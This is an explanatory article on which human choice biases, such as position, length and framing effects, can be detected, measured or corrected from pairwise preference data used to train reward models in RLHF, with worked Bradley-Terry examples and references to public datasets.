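# Which human choice biases can be identified from pairwise preference data

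## What does pairwise preference data record, and what does the usual model assume about raters?

Pairwise preference data records which of two options a person judged better. Developers of AI systems collect these judgements to train language models, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People called raters choose between two answers to the same prompt. The developers then train a reward model to predict which answer raters prefer, and adjust the language model until its answers get high scores from the reward model. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

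The usual statistical model treats raters' mistakes as random slips that cancel out over many judgements. But raters also err in consistent directions. They may favour the answer they read first, the longer one, or the one that agrees with them. A bias is a systematic departure of this kind from what the rater values. Whether preference data can reveal a bias depends on what the data contain and what the analyst is willing to assume about raters.

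### From the rater's screen to the training file

NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3*, an open dataset with 40,476 comparisons, includes a request for a JavaScript program that scrambles a sentence. The program should reverse the order of the words, reverse the letters in each word, and then insert each word's first letter between its letters. Response 1 attempts every step. Response 2 reverses the words and the letters but skips the insertion, because its last step only splits off each word's first letter and joins it back on. A rater reads the request and both responses, picks a score between −3 (Response 1 is much better) and 3 (Response 2 is much better), and explains the score in a sentence or two. Three raters gave this pair −1, −3 and −2.

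Those three scores were selected for agreement. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) had three to five people rate each pair, kept the three scores that agreed best, and discarded the pair if those three lay more than two points apart. This removes careless raters, but it would also remove a careful rater who resisted a bias the others shared, and nobody can tell afterwards which happened. The remaining raters agree closely (0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to the filtering. Close agreement is weak evidence against bias in any case, because raters who share a bias also agree with each other.

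The published record keeps the order of the two responses, the scores and the reasons, but not who the raters were or when they worked. Training code often discards more. The function in NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3* uses only the sign of the average score to label one response "chosen" and the other "rejected", and drops the rest, so a −1 can't be distinguished from a −3 and the on-screen order is lost. (For a tie, it puts Response 1 in both places and logs a warning.) Lambert describes a similar reduction in Anthropic's early work, where raters used an eight-point scale but the reward model got a binary label. Wang and colleagues, however, trained their own reward models with a formula that gives more weight to stronger preferences.

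The loss of raters' reasons may matter less than one would think, because the reasons they state may not be what caused their choices. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, gave 50 people a standard side-by-side rating task. On a fifth of the trials, the page that asked them to justify their choice showed the response they had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and some praised details found only in the rejected response. They could no longer see the two responses together at that point, so the experiment tests how well people know their own reasons, not how well they choose.

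### What public datasets log

HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released in 2022, is among the sparser preference datasets. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes each example as a conversation that ends in two candidate replies, one chosen and one rejected.

Arena is a public website where visitors vote between the replies of two anonymous models. The 2023 data from LMSYS (2023), the group that started the site, included an anonymised user ID and a timestamp for every vote. For the newer release of about 140,000 conversations, the key fields listed by LMArena (2025) include a session ID and the vote's place within the session, but no user ID. LMArena assumes that the votes in one session generally come from one person, so an analyst can follow a rater only within a single conversation. Earlier votes in that conversation can affect later ones, because the winning reply becomes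 part of the context for the next pair. Visitors also write their own prompts, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* notes that these almost never recur across pairs of models.

Community Alignment, a dataset from Meta, records much more about its raters. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) gave each of 3,603 raters a permanent ID number and recorded their age, gender, education, politics, ethnicity and country. Each rater picks the best of four responses, and at least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of responses. The only timing information in the codebook is which of the two waves of collection the data came from. In PRISM, a similar dataset, raters judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves, according to *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026). This is useful for studying confirmation bias, since a prompt can reveal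 what its writer believes.

The popular datasets mostly lack repeated judgments by the same person. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that the more widely used datasets can't be used to test whether people judge the same thing the same way when they see it again or see it reworded. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) say in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that timestamps are often available, but that rater IDs are unreliable and records of workload, breaks and earlier material are usually missing. These findings concern public data. Lambert writes that as of 2026 no open model has been released with its full human preference data and the methods behind it, so companies' internal logs may be richer.

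### The Bradley-Terry model

The model behind most of this work dates from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Write u(x) for the rater's utility for option x, a number that stands for how much the rater values it, and p for the probability that the rater picks x over y. Then

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\,[u(x)-u(y)], \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta[u(x)-u(y)]}}$$

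The left-hand side of the first equation is the log-odds of choosing x. It is zero when both options are equally likely to be chosen and positive when x is more likely. If raters choose x 70% of the time, the odds are 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, and the log-odds are ln 2.33, or about 0.85.

In the usual model, log-odds add across comparisons. If x beats y 70% of the time and y beats z 70% of the time, each comparison has log-odds of about 0.847, so the log-odds of x beating z should be about 1.69, which is a win rate of 84%. If x in fact beats z only 60% of the time, at least one of the model's assumptions is wrong, but the analyst can't tell which one from this result alone.

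β is the consistency parameter: it sets how strongly differences in utility govern choices. At β = 0 the rater tosses a coin, and at very high β the rater almost always picks the better option. Papers often call it the rationality parameter, and they call a rater who follows the formula Boltzmann-rational, after a formula of the same shape in physics. Such a rater makes random errors, and makes fewer of them when the difference is large. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, note that developers typically fix β at one value for all raters and all comparisons.

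Raters' errors make it possible to estimate how much they prefer one option to another, because error-free choices would reveal only a ranking. For example, a 95% win rate (log-odds of 2.94) indicates a much larger gap in utility than a 70% win rate does.

Training a reward model amounts to fitting this formula. Wang and colleagues start from a language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and add a layer that turns its internal state at the end of an answer into a single number, the reward r. The standard training procedure then charges a penalty for each comparison:

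$$-\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-[r(\text{chosen})-r(\text{rejected})]}}$$

When the two answers have equal rewards, the penalty is 0.69. It falls to 0.36 if the chosen answer's reward is higher by 0.85, and rises to 1.20 if it is lower by the same amount. If seven out of ten raters choose x, the average penalty is lowest at a reward gap of 0.85, where the predicted win rate for x is 70%. Most pairs get only a few labels, so the reward model has to estimate the gap partly from other, similar pairs. The penalty omits β, which is the same as setting it to 1.

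Even a perfect fit doesn't determine the absolute level of the utilities, because adding 100 to every utility leaves the differences, and therefore the predicted choices, unchanged. LMArena sets the level by fixing one model, mixtral-8x7b-instruct-v0.1, at a score of 1114 and placing all others relative to it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates the general result: for Boltzmann-rational raters, the full set of choice probabilities determines the value of every option up to an added constant, because each probability corresponds to exactly one difference. This assumes that β is known. If it isn't, the scale of the utilities is also undetermined. Log-odds of 0.85 fit a utility gap of 0.85 with β = 1, or a gap of 0.425 with β = 2. A careful rater who sees a small difference can therefore produce the same labels as a sloppy rater who sees a large one. This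 doesn't affect the ranking of answers, but it means we can't conclude from the labels that one rater cares more than another.

The utility u could be the rater's own or that of the people who designed the study. In its account of training InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, OpenAI wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) takes this to mean that raters were there to extend the designers' judgement. OpenAI wrote the raters' instructions, and tended to turn away applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. A rater who follows instructions against personal taste is accurate if u is the designers' utility, but biased if u is the rater's own.

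### Random error and bias

Suppose a rater would, on reflection, find two answers equally good, but has a bias toward length that adds 0.85 to the log-odds of choosing the longer one. The bias raises the longer answer's win rate from 50% to 70%. A hundred labels would put the win rate at 70%, give or take 9 percentage points, and ten thousand would narrow that margin to 0.9 points. The extra labels reduce the random error, but the estimate stays about 20 points too high because they don't reduce the bias.

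β can't soak this up. When two utilities are equal, the formula gives 50% for every value of β, and a lower β pulls other win rates towards 50% without ever carrying them past it. A Boltzmann-rational rater never picks the worse option more often than the better one, while a biased rater may do so reliably. If the analyst fits the usual model anyway, the bias ends up in the utilities: the longer answer gets a reward 0.85 too high, and a language model trained on that reward learns to be wordy.

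Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk explain when averaging removes the effects of a rater's state, such as strain from distressing material. Effects that are independent across raters and over time, and that centre on a stable preference, behave like extra noise and fade as labels accumulate. A persistent shift in one direction remains, even if every rater is affected independently. Their argument is theoretical, and they present the shift as a hypothesis to test, but the same arithmetic applies to any bias.

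Anchoring is relying too much on the first number or impression the rater met, as when an answer that prices a repair at $300 makes the next answer's accurate $900 seem too high. Framing is a change in choice when only the description changes. For example, a rater may like an answer that says 90% of patients survive an operation and mark down one that says 10% die. Myopia is giving too much weight to immediate results, as when a rater prefers code that runs now to code that will still be maintainable in a year. Confirmation bias is favouring whatever supports an existing belief, as when a rater who is sure that a diet works picks an answer that praises it over one that reports the trials correctly.

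### What "identifiable" means

A quantity is identifiable if, under stated assumptions, unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. The practical way to check is to look for two different explanations that predict exactly the same data. If they exist, more data of that kind will never make it possible to tell them apart.

The choices of the rater with the weakness for length, for example, can be explained in two ways. The rater may get nothing from the extra length and have a bias worth 0.85, or may value the extra detail at 0.85 and have no bias. Both explanations predict a 70% win rate here. If the bias and the value depend on length in the same way, they also predict the same win rate for every other pair, so records of who won are not enough to tell them apart. Lang and colleagues cite a more general 2018 result that, without further assumptions, nobody can learn both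 a person's values and their way of choosing from choices alone.

Three tasks are easily confused: detecting a bias (showing that it is present), measuring it (estimating its size) and correcting it (recovering what the rater would have chosen without it). Suppose two groups of raters compare the same two answers about an operation, but one answer reads "90% survive" for the first group and "10% die" for the second. That answer wins 70% of the time in the first group and 50% in the second. With enough raters, an analyst can detect a framing effect from this gap and measure it as 0.85 on the log-odds scale. To correct it, the analyst must also decide whether 70%, 50% or something in between reflects what raters really prefer. The labels don't determine the answer, so the choice requires a normative assumption, a premise about what counts as a preference and what counts as a mistake.

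How far one gets with each task depends on the kind of data:

- Bare labels are the two options and which one won, with nothing else. HH-RLHF is of this kind, and so is HelpSteer3 once the training code has trimmed it.
- Logged data adds the order on screen, the rater's identity, the time and the wording. Public datasets usually have some of these and not others.
- Designed data comes from comparisons that someone randomised, repeated or swapped on purpose. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating items in separate sessions, putting equivalent items in different words, and randomising the order of presentation.
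- Outside evidence is information other than choices, such as known correct answers, stated beliefs or response times. MultiPref, a dataset that *ResponseRank* (2025) uses, includes the time spent on each annotation, and *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) adds a record of how raters read the two answers.

The second kind, logged data, and the fourth, outside evidence, can be hard to tell apart because a website may log both. The time of day of a vote counts as logged data, but how long the rater took to decide counts as outside evidence because it reveals something about the decision beyond its result.

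Claims about what one can learn "from preference data alone" are therefore ambiguous, because the phrase can cover any of the first three kinds. A bias may be impossible to find in a file of chosen and rejected answers but easy to find when every pair was shown in both orders, so researchers with different data can correctly report opposite conclusions.

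## Why can choices alone not separate a preference from a bias?

A person's behaviour depends on what they want and how they try to get it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone cannot separate the two. The proof is set in inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its actions. Inferring a person's preferences from their choices between two answers is a simple case of this problem.

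### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann's model of a person has three parts. A reward function R assigns a number to each action in each situation. A policy π specifies what the person does in each situation. A planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy, so all the person's skill and biases are in the planner. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π. An observer sees only the policy, but the model assumes they know it perfectly, so further observation would add no information.

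Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward. The proof uses a planner that returns π whatever the reward is. A rater who always picks the longer answer may therefore value length, brevity or nothing at all.

An AI that tries to serve a person can't rule out high regret from that person's behaviour alone. Regret is the gap between what a policy achieves and what the best policy would have achieved. Whatever policy the AI follows, some reward function consistent with the person's behaviour gives it at least half the largest possible regret.

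One might reply that a planner that ignores its input is silly, and that we should prefer simpler explanations. A preference for simplicity does rescue learning from many impossibility theorems of this type. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the thing in question. Unfortunately, the silly explanations are short. For the rater who always picks the longer answer, they are:

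- (p_π, 0), an indifferent planner with a reward of zero everywhere. The rater wants nothing and picks the longer answer by reflex.
- (p_g, R_π), a greedy planner with a reward of 1 for whatever the rater in fact does and 0 for anything else. The rater wants to pick the longer answer and never slips.
- (−p_g, −R_π), an anti-greedy planner, which seeks the lowest reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the rater does. The rater hates picking the longer answer and does it every time.

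All three are short because they can be built from the simplest compatible pair, whatever it is. Running that pair's planner on its reward gives π, and a few more lines of code turn π into any of the three. None of them can be much longer than the simplest pair, so a sensible account of the rater can't be much shorter than they are.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible account will not be the simplest. It has to state the size of every bias in every setting and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also has to settle what counts as irrational, on which cultures differ. This information goes beyond π and makes the program longer. The claim that the sensible account is more complex is a conjecture with qualitative support. The proof for the three pairs also assumes a "reasonable" programming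 language, since one could design a language in which the sensible account is a single character.

A fourth pair, (−p, −R), is a problem even if the conjecture is false. The planner −p flips the sign of the reward and then does what p would do. Given −R, it flips the sign back and returns the same policy, so (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. Suppose a rater wants accurate answers and usually spots them. The reversed account is that the rater wants inaccurate answers and is terrible at finding them. This account adds only two minus signs, so the two are almost equally simple, but an AI that accepted the reversed one would aim for the opposite of what the rater wants.

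The Bradley-Terry model has the same symmetry. The log-odds β[u(x) − u(y)] stay the same if β and all the utilities change sign together. Analysts rule out the reversed solution by requiring β to be positive. This assumes that raters tend to choose what they value, which is uncontroversial but can't be inferred from the labels.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring what people want requires normative assumptions of this kind. They liken the result to David Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. They don't think the task is hopeless, because people often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes, which suggests that people share assumptions they didn't get from observation. Another approach, described in *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), is to learn the planner from tasks where the reward is already known.

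### The same problem in comparisons

Assuming that β is positive rules out the implausible case of a rater who hates good answers. But the ambiguity remains among plausible explanations, as it did for the rater biased toward long answers, and it doesn't depend on how the bias arises.

Set β = 1, and suppose that a bias adds h(x) to the appeal of option x. Then

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = [u(x)+h(x)] - [u(y)+h(y)].$$

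Any function g of the options can be moved from one term to the other, so that u′ = u + g and h′ = h − g. The sum u + h doesn't change, so neither does any win rate. Even unlimited labels therefore determine only u + h (up to an added constant), not how it splits into u and h.

For example, let X have utility 1.0 and a bias of 0.5 in its favour, and let Y have utility 1.2 and no bias. The log-odds of choosing X are 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3, so X wins 57% of the time. Other splits predict the same thing:

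| Explanation | u(X) | h(X) | u(Y) | h(Y) | X's win rate | X's win rate without the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y is better, but a bias favours X | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0 | 57% | 45% |
| X is better and there is no bias | 1.5 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 57% | 57% |
| The options are equal and bias does everything | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.2 | 57% | 50% |

The last column is what a developer would like to know, and it differs in every row.

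Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, derives the same result for human comparisons. If raters are biased towards familiar formats, for example, the fitted reward absorbs the bias exactly, and it reverses the ranking of any pair in which the bias outweighs the difference in value that raters notice. Xing also notes that a win rate near 50% can mean either that two answers are about equally good or that one is much better in a way raters rarely notice.

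A common remedy is to measure the suspect feature, such as length, and add it to the model with its own coefficient. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show that this fails whenever the model gives each answer its own quality score, because it can raise every score in proportion to the feature and lower the coefficient to match. In 48 sets of comparisons judged by language models, every value of the coefficient fitted the data equally well, and using 26 times as many comparisons did not change this. The same algebra applies to human raters, and Xu and colleagues note that specialists in psychological measurement have long known about the underlying problem.

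The remedy is risky because the software still prints an estimate. That estimate comes from the prior, the analyst's assumption about likely values before seeing any data. In this model the prior treats quality as unrelated to the feature, so the estimate counts as bias any part of an answer's apparent quality that rises with the feature. If better answers do have more of the feature, the correction removes real quality. Xu and colleagues found that the correction began to do harm once the correlation between quality and the feature passed a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the set-up.

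Comparing raters helps only partly. *BA-DPO* (2026) splits a bias into a component that all raters share and each rater's deviation from it. A reward doesn't depend on who is rating, so it can absorb the shared component but not the deviations. Suppose a feature adds 0.2 to an answer's appeal for Ana and 0.8 for Ben. Their choices reflect the difference of 0.6, but biases of 0 and 0.6 would fit those choices just as well, with the other 0.2 counted as utility. Even the 0.6 is a bias only if Ana and Ben have the same utilities, since otherwise Ben may simply like the feature more.

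### When a bias leaves a trace

The bias h stays hidden because it depends on the same thing as utility does, namely the option. A bias that depends on something else can be visible. Let s stand for the circumstances of a comparison, such as which option came first, how the question was worded or what the rater saw before. Write v for u + h, and let b(s) be the push that the circumstances give towards x:

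$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = v(x) - v(y) + b(s).$$

If s has no bearing on which option is better, an unbiased rater's choices would be invariant to s, meaning the rater would choose x equally often whatever s is. If x's win rate changes when only s changes, the analyst has detected a bias.

Suppose that coming first adds 0.4 to an option's log-odds. X then wins 67% of the time when it comes first (log-odds of 0.7) and 48% when it comes second (−0.1). If the bonus is the same size for both options, averaging the two log-odds removes it and leaves 0.3. But this 0.3 is still v(X) − v(Y), which includes the hidden 0.5 in X's favour. Averaging over the two orders removes a bias that depends on position but not one that depends on the option.

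The same pair has to be shown under different circumstances. If X had always come first, the data would contain only the 0.7, and the bonus for coming first would look like part of X's appeal. The circumstances must also be irrelevant to the judgment. A rater who learns a fact from one pair of answers and therefore judges the next pair differently has broken the invariance, but for a good reason.

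A related check needs no record of the circumstances. Log-odds add in the usual model, so they should sum to zero around a cycle (x against y, y against z, then z against x). A bias of the form h(x) − h(y) leaves that sum at zero. If the sum differs from zero by more than chance, something depends on the particular pair. This needn't be favouritism, since Xing shows that raters who pay more attention to some pairs than to others can produce the same result.

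As with the two wordings of the survival rate, when people choose differently in situations with the same possible outcomes, their choices don't show which one was right. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, illustrate this with an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler on coffee mugs. The median value of a mug was $3.12 among students who could choose between a mug and money, and $7.12 among students who first received the mug and could then sell it back. Everyone faced the same possible outcomes, so the difference seems irrational, but the data don't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

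Ferreira's *Which choices merit deference?* describes a cautious rule for such cases, proposed by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. The rule ranks x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, in any observed condition. Raters choose with some randomness, so the rule would have to compare win rates instead. It would then not rank the X and Y in the example above, because X wins more often in one order and Y in the other. Assuming an equal bonus did give a ranking, but the analyst has to defend that assumption. Ferreira also notes that the cautious rule ranks fewer pairs as observations accumulate, since each new condition is another chance for a reversal.

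Sometimes an analyst can turn a feature of the option into a circumstance. Xu and colleagues did this by showing their AI judges a terse and an elaborate version of the same content. The comparisons had not constrained the bias coefficient at all, but adding the two versions made it measurable. The log-likelihood then differed by 172.7 between some values of the coefficient, and a difference of 10 means the data are 22,000 times more probable under one value than the other. The measurement depended on the premise that both versions have the same quality, which Xu and colleagues could assume because they had written the extra words to carry no content.

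### How a modest assumption helps

*Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (Köszegi and Rabin, 2008) offers a general method for using such premises. The analyst first finds choices where what the person wants is obvious, so that the choices reveal what the person believes, and compares these beliefs with the facts. The analyst then builds a theory of the mistake and uses it to interpret choices where the person's wishes are not obvious.

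*Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* gives the example of a woman betting on a fair coin. The ticket (85, 120) pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails. After three heads in a row, she chooses (85, 120) over (120, 90), giving up $5 on the smaller prize to get the larger one on tails. After three tails, she does the reverse. When she has seen no flips, she takes the better ticket. If we assume only that she likes money and that how much she likes it doesn't depend on the coin, she must believe that tails is "due" after a run of heads, which is the gambler's fallacy.

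Suppose a woman thinks tails is likelier after three heads. She then prefers a ticket for 4 apples on heads and 4 oranges on tails to one for 5 oranges on heads and 5 apples on tails. She is giving up a piece of fruit to get oranges on the outcome she thinks likelier, so she must like oranges more than apples. Köszegi and Rabin write that her preferences are "revealed by behavior, even though they are not implemented by behavior". An observer who attributed her bets to a taste for betting on a change would learn nothing about which fruit she prefers.

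In the notation for raters, the money bets are a case where we know u, so anything else that affects the choices must be the bias. We can then subtract that bias from choices where we don't know u. For example, if comparisons with known utilities showed that the bias favours X over Y by 0.5, subtracting it from the observed 0.3 would give −0.2, so Y would be better. The subtraction is only correct if the bias is the same size in both cases.

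Finding a mistake doesn't always show what the person wants. Köszegi and Rabin give the example of a pregnant woman who wants and expects to give birth without anaesthetics, but asks for them during labour. Her behaviour fits two explanations. She may have failed to imagine the pain, in which case her later choice is the one to respect, or she may have wanted to hold out but lacked the self-control, in which case the earlier one is.

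They also point out that economists who treat people as perfectly rational need assumptions they can't test by observing choices. A person might be happier with cake when it's the only option than when they have to pick it over something else, and no choice between the two could reveal this. The usual model of raters relies on a similar assumption. A rater sees two answers side by side, while a user normally gets one, so developers have to assume that an answer's value doesn't depend on the answer shown beside it.

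### Is there an undistorted preference to recover?

The argument so far assumes that u exists and that a bias hides it. Infante and colleagues doubt that u always exists. They criticize preference purification, which tries to work out what people would choose if they reasoned without error, and they count Köszegi and Rabin among those who practise it. They argue that it treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe this agent exists.

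They imagine Joe, who takes either cake or fruit in a cafeteria, whichever is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner is Joe with unlimited intelligence, memory and self-control. He knows exactly what cake does to his health and how much he will enjoy it. But these facts may not settle how much health should count against pleasure. If they don't, he makes no error of reasoning by following his inclination, which still depends on the display. Such a person has a separate ranking for each display, with no single u underlying them.

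The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied in *On the Econ within* (2016). According to Beck's *The Econ within or the Econ above?* (2022), Hausman describes someone who cares about their health, knows that sugar binges harm it and regrets each one. We can say, without assuming an inner agent, that this person would prefer fruit if they were rational. Infante and colleagues answered Hausman in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), objecting that regret also depends on context. Joe regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but he might have regretted the fruit if he had come to the cafeteria without enough money for cake.

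Beck's own defence defines purified preferences as those a person would have if their attitudes were coherent, whether or not any mental process produces them. This definition does not need the inner agent. But attitudes can often become coherent in more than one way. The students, for example, could settle on $3.12 for the mug or on $7.12.

Researchers can also ask people which of their choices they stand by. *When Choices Are Mistakes*, by Nielsen and Rehbeck, reports a laboratory experiment that paid participants to say which rules of consistent choice they wanted to follow, then had them choose between lotteries. When their choices broke those rules, many participants revised the choices, which is good evidence that people regard some of their inconsistencies as mistakes. Ferreira would defer to the choices that people say they would want to repeat, and cites a survey of 929 people in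 which 28% of the choices they expected to make differed from the ones they would want themselves to make. Such answers come from outside the choice data, and Ferreira accepts that framing can affect them too.

Ghafouri and colleagues raise the same doubt about the raters who help train AI systems, arguing that they often form a preference on the spot, or answer without having one, especially on questions of value. But they expect stable preferences where one answer is clearly better. Infante and colleagues similarly accept that when energy companies sell the same electricity at different prices, a customer who pays more than necessary has made a mistake, because price ranks the offers independently of what the customer thinks.

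How much the objection matters for preference data therefore depends on the question put to the rater. A rater asked which answer gives the correct dose of a drug can be wrong about a fact. But if the task is to pick the kinder of two letters of condolence, and the choice changes with the order of the letters, there may be no underlying preference to recover. Developers who still need a single number can average over the two orders. Infante and colleagues call this kind of adjustment regularisation, and they accept it as long as nobody presents the result as what the person really wanted.

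## Can a habit of picking the first or the second option be detected?

Position bias is a tendency to pick an option because of where it appears, for example first rather than second. It is the easiest bias to identify in preference data because researchers can swap the order of two answers without changing the answers, and few people would argue that coming first makes an answer better. If an answer's win rate changes with the order alone, the raters have a position bias.

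### The slot-advantage model

Statisticians worked on this problem long before anyone trained AI systems on preferences. In a taste test, a sample may win because the judge tried it first, and in sport the home team has an edge. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, give a formula for both cases that Davidson and Beaver proposed in 1977. Each option has a worth π, and coming first multiplies that worth by a constant γ. When x comes first, it wins with probability

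$$p=\frac{\gamma\,\pi_x}{\gamma\,\pi_x+\pi_y}.$$

On the log-odds scale the multiplication becomes an addition. Write u for ln π and s for ln γ, and call s the slot advantage. With β = 1, the log-odds of choosing x are

$$u(x)-u(y)+s \ \text{ when } x \text{ comes first}, \qquad u(x)-u(y)-s \ \text{ when } x \text{ comes second}.$$

A negative s means that raters favour the second slot.

Suppose the utility of x exceeds that of y by 0.8 and the slot advantage s is 0.4. The log-odds that x wins are then 1.2 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, so x wins 77% of the time in one order and 60% in the other. Without the bias, it would win 69% of the time. An analyst can recover both values from the two win rates alone by converting them back to log-odds. Half the sum of the log-odds is the utility difference, and half their difference is the slot advantage. With 100 labels in each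 order, the gap of 17 percentage points has a margin of error of about 13 points, so a study of this size could barely detect the bias and would measure it poorly.

The recovered 0.8 still includes any bias that depends on the answer itself. Xu and colleagues could not measure their AI judges' preference for wordy answers from ordinary comparisons, but they could measure the advantage of being shown first. It was about +1.08 for Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B and −1.30 for Gemini-2.5-flash-lite. Given two equally good answers, Qwen would pick the first one 75% of the time and Gemini 21% of the time.

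Many datasets have too few labels per pair to compute log-odds for each one. The analyst can still estimate the slot advantage if raters judge many pairs once in each order and the two judgments are independent. In the example, raters choose the first slot both times in 31% of pairs and the second slot both times in 14%. The log of the ratio of these shares is 0.8, which is twice the slot advantage. This value doesn't depend on how much the two options differ in utility, so the analyst can combine easy pairs with hard ones.

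The total number of reversals is a much worse measure of position bias. Even without it, a rater who makes random errors would reverse 43% of pairs that differ by 0.8. A slot advantage of 0.4 raises this only to 45%.

### Why averaging win rates pulls them towards 50%

Counterbalancing means showing each option equally often in each slot, either by showing every pair in both orders or by randomising the order. *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs* describes a version for search engines that groups neighbouring results into pairs and swaps them at random. This makes clicks on the two results within each pair comparable, and users barely notice because no result moves by more than one place.

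After counterbalancing, analysts often average the two win rates, which can understate a preference when the position bias is strong. In the example, the average is 68%, close to the correct 69%. But if s were 2, x would win 94% of the time when first and 23% when second, and the average would be 59%. This happens because the curve that turns log-odds into probabilities flattens near 0% and 100%, so adding 2 to the log-odds raises the win rate from 69% by only 25 points, while subtracting 2 lowers it by 46. Averaging the log-odds instead gives the correct 0.8 in both cases.

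*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the averaged win rates also stop fitting the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose y is better than a third option z by another 0.8, and s is still 2. The averaged win rates then imply log-odds of 0.35 for x over y and 0.35 for y over z. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds for x over z should be the sum of these, 0.70, but the averaged win rates imply 0.79. Cai and colleagues therefore estimate the utilities and the slot advantage together.

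This compression can create false findings. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which language models chose between a human-written and a model-written description of the same product. Llama 3.1 70B chose its own descriptions over the human ones 63% of the time, about 20 points less often than it chose other models' descriptions. Position bias explained most of this apparent dislike of its own writing. Llama decided 72% of the comparisons with its own text by position, against 26% of the others, which pulled the 63% figure towards 50%. Among items where the same description won in both orders, Llama chose its own text 83% of the time, and the gap between its own and other models' text almost vanished.

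Dropping pairs whose winner changes when the order is swapped is a reasonable check for judges that rarely make random errors. With noisy raters, it overestimates the strength of the preference. In the example, the remaining pairs would give log-odds of 1.6 for x, twice the correct value.

### When position can't be separated from quality

Randomising the order stops the bias from favouring one system even if nobody logged the order, but the labels then contain only win rates averaged over both orders. An advantage of 2 for the first option produces exactly the same averages as an advantage of 2 for the second, so the direction of the bias is lost. Averaging also pulls the win rates toward 50%, which looks much like ordinary carelessness. Recording which option came first in each comparison would solve both problems.

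If a company tests a new model against older ones and always shows the new model's answer first, any advantage from being shown first is mixed with the new model's quality. *BayesJudge* (2026) proves that the two effects cannot be separated when the answers appear in only one order.

The company may not need to repeat the whole study. Cai and colleagues give an exact condition for identifying the slot advantage, s. It depends on loops, which are chains of comparisons that start and end at the same option. Each step in a loop counts as +1 if it goes from the option that came first to the one that came second, and −1 if it goes the other way. The utilities cancel around the loop, leaving s times the total count. Both s and the utilities can be identified if the comparisons connect all the options and at least one loop has a nonzero total. The shortest such loop is a pair shown in both orders,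 which has a total of 2.

A loop of three comparisons also works, because three position effects of equal size can't cancel out. The company could compare two of its older models, A and B, with A shown first. It would then add the log-odds of the new model over A to the log-odds of A over B and subtract the log-odds of the new model over B, which leaves s. This method assumes that s is the same for every pair and that log-odds add up as in the Bradley-Terry model. Swapping the order within a pair is safer because it needs neither assumption.

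Raters may also differ in their habits. If half of them have a slot advantage of +2 and the other half −2, x wins 59% of the time in both orders. The pooled data then show no position bias, and the utility difference estimated from them is 0.35 instead of the true 0.8. To find the bias, the analyst needs rater IDs and enough comparisons in varied order from each person.

*Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues, 2019) models crowdsourced work by assuming that a worker judges the options properly with some probability and otherwise reacts to irrelevant features such as position. This resembles inattention more than a constant bias toward one position. Suppose a rater compares the options properly 80% of the time and otherwise picks the first, and x is better by 0.8 in log-odds. The usual correction, half the sum of the log-odds of choosing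 x in the two orders, gives 0.66, which underestimates the difference.

An analyst can tell the two mechanisms apart if the data include some close pairs and some lopsided pairs, each shown in both orders. Under inattention, moving an option from second to first raises its win rate by 20 points for every pair. A slot advantage of 0.4 also adds 20 points when the options are equal, but only 4 when they differ by 3.

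By the same arithmetic, a constant slot advantage s produces more position bias when the two options are close in quality. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that GPT-4's position bias was more noticeable between models of similar quality and could almost disappear when one was much better. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, also reports that the bias is greatest when the quality gap is small. This pattern isn't evidence that s itself changes, because a constant s predicts it.

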